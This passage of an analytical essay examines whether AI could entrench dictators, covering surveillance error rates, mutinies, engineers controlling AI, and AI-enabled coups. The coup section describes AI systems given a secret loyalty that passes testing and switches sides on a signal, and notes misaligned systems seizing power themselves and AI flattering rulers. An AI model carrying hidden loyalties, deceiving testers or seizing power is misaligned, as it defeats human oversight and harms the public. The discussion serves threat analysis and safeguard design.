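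That conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because the police could give a second test to everyone the first one flags and act only against people who fail both. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the 10,000.

| Tests a person must fail | Opponents flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
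| One | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 |

With three tests, more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be opponents, even though opponents would be as rare as before. If the dilemma persists, it must have a cause other than the rarity of opponents.

The tests may make the same mistakes. A dissident's sister, or a journalist who interviews dissidents, will have suspicious contacts in her phone records, emails and travel history. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent people fail every test for such reasons. The second test then leaves about 1,090 innocent people under suspicion, and the third about 1,001. Further tests of the same kind would clear almost no one else. The police would need a different kind of evidence, and might get it by having an AI pose as a fellow dissident to see who incriminates themselves. Extra computing power helps a great deal if it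 lets the police use records they previously had no time to read, but not if it only reruns the same model on the same records.

The opponents may also change their behaviour. They can leave their phones at home, invent new slang or meet in person, and innocent people have no reason to do any of this carefully. If opponents hide well enough that each test catches only half of them, the calibration dilemma returns in full. If the police act only against people who fail all three independent tests, they catch an average of 1.25 of the ten opponents. If they act against anyone who fails even one, they catch 8.75, along with nearly 30,000 innocent people.

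False alarms also accumulate when the system runs repeatedly. A test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent people each day, with errors independent from one day to the next, would flag 97 per cent of them at least once within a year. A regime that screens people continuously therefore needs far better accuracy than one that screens them once, or a way to ignore alarms that do not persist.

A final difficulty is that the number of opponents can change. In the factory example, one worker would protest alone, and the other 99 would join only if enough people already had. A perfect test for people planning to protest would identify only that one worker. To predict the revolt, the police would have to know how large the protest had to be before each of the others would join, and many of the workers might not know that themselves until it happened.

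Corrupted data can undermine any of these tests. Officials whose superiors demand stability may suppress alerts, while those who want to look vigilant may invent threats. Companies that sell surveillance systems to the state also have a reason to overstate how well the systems work. If all three tests use the same false records, their errors are no longer independent.

### What false alarms cost a regime

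Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of the damage is China's health codes. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code according to the risk that they were infected. A red code could stop people from travelling or even leaving home, sometimes by mistake and with no practical way to appeal. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against the lockdowns with blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to block. On 7 December the government lifted most of the restrictions, the kind of sudden reversal that Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash".

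The episode only partly fits their dilemma. The codes were meant to detect infection rather than disloyalty, the officials in Henan deliberately misused them, and the lockdowns confined whole cities regardless of the colour of people's codes. The regime also gave up a policy but kept power, and it later detained some of the demonstrators.

Stalin's regime tolerated far worse errors. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police arrested about 1.6 million people, close to 1 per cent of the population, and shot some 680,000 of them. Moscow gave each region quotas to fill, and most of the victims had plotted nothing. The proportion of people affected was about the same as in the example of the 99 per cent test, but the consequences were much harsher. Stalin stayed in power for another 15 years, though the purge hurt his regime by removing tens of thousands of army officers shortly before the German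 invasion of 1941.

A ruler with AI might be able to rely on measures milder than arrest against the people his system flags, such as refusing them train tickets, slowing down their messages or watching them more closely. He might also have enough police to check the false alarms. A 1 per cent error rate in a country of 1.4 billion people produces 14 million of them. If each takes an officer an hour to check, one round of screening would occupy about 7,000 officers for a year, and China has around two million police. Daily screening at the same error rate would require roughly 2.5 million officers.

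False alarms would harm the regime more if they weakened people's reason to obey. Fear keeps people obedient when dissent is much more dangerous than compliance. If the police punish 99 per cent of opponents and 1 per cent of everybody else, keeping quiet is much safer. It offers far less protection if opponents hide so well that the police catch only half of them, and the police respond by arresting 30 per cent of the innocent. Some people may then decide that they have little to lose by dissenting. The regime also loses the work of the people it locks up and any honest information they might have given it.

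False accusations are less of a problem when a ruler watches his own elite, the group that removes most dictators. Suppose he has 500 generals, ministers and party bosses, five of whom are plotting. A test that is 99 per cent accurate would probably catch all five and wrongly accuse about five others. Many dictators would accept that. But the test is unlikely to be so accurate for these people, because they know how the surveillance works, one of them may run it, and they have legitimate reasons to meet in private.

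### A ruler who could read everything

An aligned AI that could read every message, listen through every phone and inspect every set of accounts would help a ruler most in monitoring his officials. Roberts notes that machines may ease the problem of relying on people whose incentives differ from the government's. In China in 1959, such an AI could have estimated the harvest from satellite images, then compared that estimate with the grain weighed and loaded onto trains. A county that reported double its real harvest would have had to fake all of this evidence consistently.

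Chinese leaders have already learned about local officials in a similar way, from online complaints. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions about corruption and protests. The posts could help predict corruption charges against particular officials a year ahead. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), the Chinese state lets people complain online, where it can learn from them, but tries to stop them from organising.

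Officials would still install and repair the sensors, and some would tamper with them. A determined ruler could probably catch most of this by comparing sources that different people control, but it is less clear that he would want to. AI systems trained to win their users' approval often flatter them, so a ruler who rewarded pleasant answers could recreate Mao's problem even though the system had no fear of punishment.

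Subjects would be harder to read than officials, because a ruler can check an official's report by weighing the grain but has no similar way to check what somebody thinks. An AI that followed a person for years might guess his opinions well from his jokes, purchases and friends. More information would also clear many innocent people, such as a dissident's sister whose messages were about their mother's health. It would not clear everyone, because some innocent people behave the way conspirators do.

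People who wanted to hide would have to stay off their devices and meet out of range of every microphone. This protects a small group who already trust one another, such as officers in the same regiment, but it is a poor way to organise a mass movement among strangers. Surveillance can therefore help a ruler even when it doesn't reveal what people think, because the precautions they take against it keep them apart. In the factory, the ruler wouldn't have to know how many protesters each worker was waiting for if he could remove the first protester before a second worker saw him.

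That only works while the opposition is small or scattered. After the protests of 2022, Iran installed AI cameras in the streets to identify women who broke the law on covering their hair. A great many women kept breaking it in public, so the calibration dilemma had little to do with this. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government put the protests down with live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Cameras could identify protesters, but the regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot them.

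## Can a ruler do without soldiers and workers?

Other governments facing revolt have also depended on men who were willing to shoot. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that a Roman emperor could drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but had to persuade his own guards to follow him. A ruler also depends on workers and officials, who can stop work. AI might end this dependence by doing all these jobs.

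### When soldiers refuse

In March 1917 crowds filled the streets of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, to protest against bread shortages and the war. Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison to restore order, and on 11 March soldiers of the Volhynian regiment fired into a crowd and killed dozens. The next morning they refused to go out again, and an officer died soon afterwards. They went round the nearby barracks urging other regiments to join them, partly for their own safety, since the army could easily have punished a single mutinous regiment. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides. The tsar gave up his throne three days later.

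In Beijing in 1989, the army eventually obeyed orders to suppress the protests. When the government declared martial law on 20 May, crowds surrounded the first convoys and argued with the soldiers, and the troops pulled back. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters. His superiors removed him, and a court later sent him to prison for five years. The leadership brought in more units from other parts of the country, and on the night of 3 June troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and possibly many more. Xu's army took part under other officers.

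Soldiers who dislike their orders are in much the same position as the factory workers who privately hate the government. A soldier who disobeys alone may be executed, but he is fairly safe if the whole garrison disobeys, so he has to guess what the others will do. The Petrograd mutineers made that guess easier by going from barracks to barracks. In Beijing, one general refused his orders, but the rest of the army went ahead without him.

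The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the outcome of a coup depends largely on what officers expect one another to do. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another, so plotters try to seize the broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won. In February 1981 a group of Spanish officers took the parliament hostage and put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television that night and told the army to defend the constitution. The other commanders then knew which side their colleagues would probably take, and the coup collapsed.

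In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, including soldiers' friends and relatives, which makes soldiers more likely to defect. Campaigns that won defections were much more likely to succeed, but some of the defections may have happened because the campaign was already winning, since soldiers also abandon a government that looks finished.

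Mass protest has since become less effective. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Governments resisted these movements with human soldiers and police, so automated forces would add to an advantage they already have.

### What disloyalty costs a dictator

Guarding against a mutiny weakens a dictator's state even if no mutiny ever happens. The general who is best at winning wars is also best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to promote loyal but less capable people and end up with a state that handles crises badly. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes this trade-off in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), which builds on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. A dictator could use AI to escape the trade-off, either by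 watching his subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has shown how far a ruler may go without either solution. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the country's most senior generals. That left only one of the six men Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, a disciplinary official who has never commanded troops in the field. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* interprets the purge and the army's growing interest in AI as two responses to the same distrust.

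The Chinese army's own newspaper has repeatedly promised that human commanders will have the final say over AI. It published 45 articles with this promise in 2018 and 153 in 2025, an increase somewhat faster than that of its AI coverage as a whole. These counts come from keyword searches and measure what the newspaper prints, which may differ from what the army does. Still, such frequent repetition probably reflects a real worry.

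### Armies without soldiers

In their Forethought report on lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rebellion. In the first, soldiers or police start the revolt or choose not to stop it, as in Petrograd. In the second, the rebels win even though the regime's supporters fight for it throughout.

If AI systems aligned with the ruler did all the essential jobs, a revolt like Petrograd's could not happen, because there would be no soldiers with relatives in the crowd or soldiers who would change sides once the rest of the garrison had. This argument holds only if the systems are aligned with the ruler and stay aligned, which is a separate problem, and only if they do every essential job. If drones patrolled the streets but people still armed and refuelled them, those people could mutiny.

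Rebels might still try to defeat the machines by force, but Finnveden and colleagues think success would be implausible if the regime were powerful enough. A dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered all its possible opponents, so it could watch anyone who might become dangerous with little effort. It might only have to stop people from doing a few things, such as building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength.

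Weaker forces have often beaten stronger ones, but rebels against a dictator with an army of drones would lack some of the advantages the Taliban had in Afghanistan. The Taliban outlasted the United States, which had far more money and better weapons, but American troops could go home and American voters had grown tired of the war. A dictator fighting in his own capital has nowhere to withdraw to, and losing drones would not leave soldiers' families grieving. If he ruled a world government, the rebels would also have no foreign refuge like the one the Taliban had in Pakistan.

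A reader who replied to Gunitsky pointed out a different weakness: if a state ran on data centres, an enemy could destroy it by destroying them. In Finnveden and colleagues' scenario, a dominant institution keeps copies of its essential systems in many places, so that no local attack could destroy it. But a regime that had only just automated its army might still depend on two or three large sites.

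### How a few people could seize power

The same technology could also help someone who doesn't yet rule to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson discusses in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Coup plotters have always needed recruits, any of whom could betray them or lose his nerve. AI workers could replace most of those recruits, and the paper describes three ways this might happen.

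- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of government could order military AI systems that obey him personally. He could then ignore an election result or a court, and no general could stop him by refusing to cooperate.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at the company that trains the systems could make them secretly loyal to him. The systems would pass their tests, the army would deploy them, and they would change sides on his signal. If they also helped to design the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on.
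- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control much more capable AI than anyone else has. They could set millions of copies to work on planning, hacking and weapons design without hiring anybody who might talk.

All three depend on AI that is much more capable or much more widely deployed than today's, and on the people in charge neglecting some fairly obvious precautions. Whoever plants a secret loyalty would also have to hide it from every tester. Davidson and colleagues consider these dangers serious in established democracies as well as in weak states, because a coup ordinarily needs the cooperation of too many people to succeed, and AI could remove that need.

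A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a coup-maker would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control it in the meantime. Misaligned systems could seize power for themselves instead. This risk should deter a cautious plotter, but a desperate or overconfident one might ignore it.

Automation has both benefits and risks for a sitting dictator. A coup plotter usually has to win over many officers who command separate units. If one system controls every unit, a plotter only has to gain control of that system.

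### An economy that doesn't need its people

Workers can also bring down a government by stopping work. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah, and the country's oil output fell from about six million barrels a day to less than one million by the end of the year. The shah had a large, well-equipped army, but it could not run the oilfields properly. He left the country in January 1979. The strikers were a tiny fraction of Iran's workforce, but they had power because the state depended on the oil they produced.

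In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues model how widely a ruler has to share his wealth. They call the people who could help choose a ruler the selectorate, of size *S*, and the supporters he needs to stay in power the winning coalition, of size *W*. *R* is the state's revenue.

In a simplified version of their theory, a supporter considers helping a rival take power. If the rival kept him in the new coalition, he would get at most an equal share of the revenue, *R*/*W*. But the rival can choose any *W* people from the selectorate of *S* people, so the supporter's chance of a place is *W*/*S* and his expected gain is at most *R*/*W* × *W*/*S*, or *R*/*S*. The ruler can keep him loyal by paying slightly more than this, so the whole coalition costs about *R* × *W*/*S*.

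A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters out of a possible 100,000 has to spend about 1 per cent of his revenue on their loyalty. If AI allowed him to rule with only ten supporters, he would have to spend 0.01 per cent, and could keep the rest or spend it on machines.

Oil states are the nearest real example of governments that can survive without taxing their people. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil-rich developing countries were about 50 per cent more likely to be autocracies than those without oil. An oil government doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and it can pay for subsidies and a large police force.

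Comparing countries in this way may be misleading, since a country can be both oil-rich and autocratic for unrelated reasons. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as their income from natural resources rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies, mostly in the 1970s. If they are right, the effect depends on who gets the money, and AI would end a ruler's dependence on his people only if he owned or could tax the data centres.

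In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that oil wealth helped autocracies survive by reducing the risk that a rival autocratic group would overthrow them. It did not clearly reduce the chance of a transition to democracy. Oil income was also associated with higher military spending, which suggests that rulers used the money to keep their officers content. A ruler made rich by AI could do the same while he still had officers.

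Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies that earn their income from AI will have little reason to invest in people, because educated, healthy workers will no longer make them richer. The analogy understates the change in one respect, because an oil state still needs soldiers, doctors and oil workers, whereas AGI could do all their jobs. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, from Georgetown University, adds that the loss of paid work would leave civil society with fewer resources to resist a regime that was also automating violence.

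An AI economy could be harder to seize than an oilfield. It needs chips, electricity and software, often from different companies and countries. The owners of those companies might also become powerful enough to challenge the ruler. Oil wealth doesn't always corrupt governments. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put most of the state's oil income into a public fund.

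A government that doesn't need its people may still treat them well. Several Gulf monarchies provide their citizens with free healthcare and well-paid public jobs, and a state made far richer by AGI could do the same at very little cost. Its citizens would live comfortably, but they would have no way to make the state keep providing these benefits.

Workers would probably lose their bargaining power at different times. If AI did 95 per cent of a country's work and the last 5 per cent included repairing power lines, the repair crews could stop everything, which would put them in the position of the Iranian oil workers. A ruler would therefore probably depend on workers until machines could do nearly all the essential jobs, even if most people lost their bargaining power much sooner.

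*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure on governments weakens, even if nobody plans it and every step seems reasonable at the time. Officials who rely on AI for their information and decisions may lose control along with everyone else, so the paper does not predict a secure dictator at the end.

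### The last mile

So far, AI has helped rulers mostly by showing them what people are doing. In *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that surveillance alone does not enforce a ruler's orders. Autocrats still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

If a camera recognises a wanted dissident in a railway station, an officer still has to arrest her. He may arrive late on purpose, take a bribe or warn her because he went to school with her brother. Better cameras only mean that he is sent out more often. If surveillance reveals ten times as many offenders, the police must make ten times as many arrests or let most of them go.

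A ruler can close part of this gap without machines that use force. Software can freeze a bank account or refuse a train ticket without any officer's agreement. Surveillance that makes people censor themselves also reduces the need for physical repression, as CNAS noted in 2020. Both methods work best on people who have something to lose and expect most others to comply, and they did not prevent the Iranian protests of January 2026.

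The ruler can also use AI to watch the enforcers, for example by checking whether an officer went to the station and how long he took. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) warns that autocrats will use surveillance to root out officials who work slowly on purpose, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. Such officials have often quietly protected democracy, and Nagawa thinks democracies will have to create new protections for them.

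China has already tried something like this on its bureaucrats. According to Gunitsky, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The software apparently worked, but the state still needed those officials, so they had the power to get rid of it.

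Governments are at an early stage of automating the work itself. Russia's digital minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both statements describe what governments hope to do. The Russian state broadcaster RT already uses some AI-generated news presenters, and its head has said that they need no salary and will never be arrested. They also won't protest on air, as a Russian television editor did in 2022 by interrupting a broadcast with an anti-war sign.

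Automation has changed war faster than policing. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with drones and ground robots, without infantry. People operated the machines from a distance, and others had to build, transport and repair them. Remote control makes killing safer for the operator, who can still refuse to do it. Domestic policing may be harder to automate than an attack on a trench, because police have to search flats, separate families and take people away alive.

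Lian's objection is therefore strong against claims that present-day AI has made autocrats secure, but much weaker against the argument about AGI, which assumes machines that could do a policeman's whole job. Before such machines arrived, soldiers and police would be able to see that they were going to be replaced. This would give them a good reason to act while they still could, although each would again have to guess whether the others would join in.

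### The engineers in charge

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that a ruler can stop depending on people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer could decide which threats the ruler hears about or, during a coup, delay alerts by a few hours or switch off a recognition system. The ruler might notice too late.

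Selectorate theory helps explain why this is a problem. The cost of loyalty depends on *W*/*S*, the share of potential supporters whom the ruler needs, and automation can shrink both numbers. Suppose the ruler needs ten engineers, and only 20 people in the country can do the job. He has far fewer people to pay than before, but he can't easily replace any of them. A disloyal engineer has an even chance of a place under the next ruler, and the ten together can demand about half the state's revenue.

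Russia's treatment of its technology workers fits this reasoning. When many of them fled after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered tax breaks for their firms, cheap mortgages and exemptions from military service. As Gunitsky explains, a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all. The exemptions also met the ordinary needs of a wartime economy, and they do not show that Russian engineers have gained any political power.

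A ruler could limit the danger by requiring several engineers to approve each order. Suppose, for illustration, that five engineers control the machines, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a particular order and a 1 per cent chance of joining a plot.

| Approvals an order needs | Chance that refusals block it | Chance that plotters can command the machines |
|---|---|---|
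| Any one of the five | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | 41% | 1 in 10 billion |

If the engineers decide independently, requiring three approvals makes both dangers small, so a ruler could survive giving control to a few people. But engineers who work together would not decide independently, and three who had become friends might turn against the ruler as easily as one. The rule also covers only orders. An engineer could hide a flaw in the software during routine maintenance without anyone's approval, and finding the flaw might take another engineer.

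Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI systems and will have to rent them from abroad. Gunitsky notes that OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates. Rulers have long used foreign guards to protect against coups, because foreigners have no relatives in rival factions. Bahrain, for example, has staffed its police largely with Pakistanis. But a foreign AI supplier answers to its own government. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

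A world dictator would have no foreign government to fear, and AGI could in principle maintain itself. One AI researcher told Gunitsky that systems would soon be fully autonomous. If so, the engineers would lose their power, as the soldiers had. But then no one could check the machines for the ruler, so he would have to rely on other machines to do it.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

If people's ability to refuse has limited rulers, one remedy is to give AI systems a similar ability. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when users tell them to break it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

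Davidson and colleagues also recommend that military AI should not be loyal to any one person, and that independent experts should test it for secret loyalties. They suggest that an army could buy systems from several developers, so that a hidden instruction in one would not affect them all. They say developers should share their most powerful systems with more than one part of government and with outside overseers, so that no small group has sole access.

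It can be hard for an AI system to judge when to refuse an order. In a constitutional crisis both sides usually claim that the law supports them, and the system might have to decide within minutes who the lawful president is. If it refused too readily, an army could fail to defend the country against a real attack or coup. If millions of copies of one model made the same mistake, no human colleague would be there to disagree. Some people would also object to letting machines overrule an elected government. A narrower rule, such as refusing to fire on unarmed people, would require less legal judgement but would block fewer of a would-be dictator's orders.

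The law is also a poor safeguard once the dictator writes it. He could legalise whatever he wanted the machines to do, as the Nazi government did with its Enabling Act of 1933. A system that followed a fixed moral code would not have this weakness, but he could replace it with a model that had never learned to refuse, or retrain it if he controlled the model. A ruler who had retrained one copy of an AI commander could install it in every unit at once, whereas the Chinese leadership had to find new officers for Xu Qinxian's army.

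These safeguards are therefore most useful before anyone has seized power, while courts, legislators and rival companies can still inspect the systems and object to changes. A president planning a coup would have to retrain the army's AI first, and the engineers he asked to do it could refuse or tell somebody.

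## Military defeat and the pressure of rival states

A ruler whose machines obeyed every order at home could still lose a war to another state. Rival states can also weaken a regime without invading it, by overtaking it in technology or by showing its people a better way to live. A ruler would need an enormous lead over every other state to be safe from these threats, and some researchers think AI could provide that lead.

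### Conquest, competition and example

Foreign armies have destroyed several of the worst regimes. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, lists Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. The conqueror need not be a democracy, as communist Vietnam showed when it invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks.

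Invaders often get help from a regime's existing enemies. The Aztec empire was about a century old when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with some 500 soldiers. Tens of thousands of people from rival and subject cities joined him, smallpox killed many of the defenders, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521.

Conquest mostly threatens rulers who start wars. Germany, Italy and Japan all attacked other countries, and the Khmer Rouge raided Vietnamese villages. This helps explain why conquest ended so many totalitarian regimes but removed only 16 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's count. States have rarely tried to seize large territories in the past fifty years, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that they sometimes still try. A cautious dictator with nuclear weapons already has little reason to fear invasion.

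Competition between states can change a regime even without an invasion. Forethought's lock-in report gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed firearms during its long isolation. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government hurried to rearm, but so did its domestic opponents, who overthrew it in 1868. The new rulers built railways, factories and a conscript army to strengthen Japan against its rivals, but they did not build a democracy.

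This pressure can also take a long time to work. The Soviet Union competed with a much richer rival for decades. Yet according to the Hoover Institution, its leaders kept the same command economy from 1930 to 1985 and tried only cosmetic reforms.

The example of richer and freer countries affects what people believe. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. His 2005 Econlib post describes a "totalitarian dilemma": a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind its rivals, but this exposure may demoralise them.

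Some evidence suggests that faith in communism had gone by the end. The New York Review of Books (1991) observed that the hard-liners who tried to save communism in Moscow that August, like those in Beijing in 1989, relied on force and did not appeal to communist doctrine. The Chinese party survived, the magazine argued, because Deng Xiaoping sided with the hard-liners, whereas Mikhail Gorbachev did not. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2010) that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and kept power. Nobody can test that claim, but it implies that a foreign example is dangerous only to rulers who are unwilling to kill. North Korea is still totalitarian, even though Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland.

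Contact with rival states has a weaker effect on ordinary people than one might expect. Orwell's superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* forbid contact with foreigners, but Caplan, writing on Econlib, doubts that such contact would seriously endanger a totalitarian system and thinks rulers who ban it are paranoid. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could receive West German television were more satisfied with their regime than those who could not, apparently because they enjoyed the entertainment.

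AI could help a ruler escape Caplan's dilemma. A state that wants to reproduce foreign science needs people who understand it. If AI systems read the journals and did the research, the ruler could keep up with his rivals without sending any future minister abroad.

### Why dictators often fight badly

A dictator's defences against a coup can ruin his army. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq, to see why some authoritarian armies fight much better than others. Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict training exercises, make most decisions themselves and stop commanders from talking to one another. These measures hinder plotters, but they also make it harder for the army to coordinate an attack.

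Saddam Hussein ran his army this way when he invaded Iran in 1980. After a series of defeats, he gave his commanders more freedom and let selected units train properly. In April 1988 the army took less than two days to retake the Faw peninsula, which it had lost two years earlier. The country, the ruler and the enemy were the same as before, so these changes probably made a real difference. They don't fully explain the victory, because Iraq also used nerve gas and had far more weapons than Iran by then.

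Dictators also make poor decisions about war because their subordinates hide bad news. In the spring of 1941, Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade. The head of his military intelligence knew that Stalin did not expect an attack, and dismissed much of the evidence as disinformation. The Soviet army was badly unprepared when Germany invaded in June.

The best-known figures on how often democracies and dictatorships win wars come from Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002). In the wars they counted between 1816 and 1987, democracies won 76 per cent of the time and dictatorships 46 per cent. Democracies did best in the wars they started, winning 93 per cent. Reiter and Stam think that elected leaders choose their wars carefully because voters punish defeat, and that soldiers from democracies show more initiative.

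Other researchers have challenged these results. Michael Desch argued in 2002 that many of the victorious democracies were much stronger than their opponents, or had authoritarian allies who did much of the fighting. Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in 2009, counting draws and separating the states that began each war from those that joined later, and found that the democratic advantage largely disappeared. Jessica Weeks found that dictators who answer to a party or a group of senior officials choose their wars about as well as democracies do, while personalist dictators do worse.

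Totalitarian states can also fight well when their leaders make it a priority. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan points out that communist regimes gave people good incentives in the military, the secret police and the space programme, and often achieved world-class results. The Soviet army was badly unprepared in 1941 but took Berlin in 1945.

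Aligned AI would remove much of the handicap that Talmadge describes. If a dictator had no reason to fear a mutiny, he could train an automated army as hard as he liked and let it share information freely. He could also get an honest estimate of his chances before starting a war, but it would help only if he believed it. Stalin dismissed many accurate warnings of the German invasion in 1941.

### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

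Fighting better would help an autocrat against his rivals, but it would not free him from them. For that he would need a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that AI might provide one, and later researchers have filled in the details. The argument has four steps:

1. One state or company gets ahead in AI.
2. It uses its AI to speed up AI research, and its lead grows.
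3. It turns the lead into overwhelming military or economic power.
4. It uses that power to stop anyone else from catching up.

Whether the lead lasts long enough depends on how quickly AI improves. Bostrom noted that in past technology races the second country usually followed the first within a few months or years. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few weeks, the leader could finish before anyone else had properly started. If it took ten years, several countries would probably get there at about the same time.

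Leads in AI have so far been short. OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI had made o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing how its performance improved with more computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

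If AI took over the research, a laboratory could do a year's work, at today's pace, every month. A seven-month lead would then equal seven years of today's progress. Spies and engineers who changed jobs would still carry secrets at human speed, so a stolen design might be obsolete before anyone could use it. But the rival's AI might be good at spying too, and stealing the leader's latest model could close most of the gap at once.

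### When a lead grows by itself

The economist Tobias Sytsma studies the second and third steps in a model published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI technology and in how widely they have deployed it. If we call these gaps *x* and *z*, the simplest version of the model is

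d*x*/d*t* = λₓ*x* + β*z*  
d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ_z*z*.

A gap in technology closes on its own when λₓ is negative, as it normally is because of copying. A gap in deployment likewise closes on its own when λ_z is negative. The number β measures how much a country learns by using its AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Even when both λs are negative, the gaps widen if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

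Suppose each gap would shrink at 20 per cent a year by itself, so λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the leader pulls away even though the follower is copying as fast as before. In an intelligence explosion, where better AI directly speeds up the making of still better AI, λₓ is positive.

A chip shortage slows the leader, but the follower may still not catch up, because the leader can spend its extra income on more chips, use them to deploy more AI, and earn still more.

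Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies moved back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those runs included an intelligence explosion.

These proportions are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60 per cent of the runs assumed that a technological lead reinforces itself. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should expect far fewer extreme outcomes. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and leaves out alliances.

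Even so, Sytsma's analysis helps show when rivals could respond. Sytsma tested severe restrictions on chips, supply chains and new infrastructure, imposed once the leader was five times richer. They prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one. A follower might not be able to impose them anyway, unless it controlled something the leader needed, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

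### Outgrowing the rest of the world

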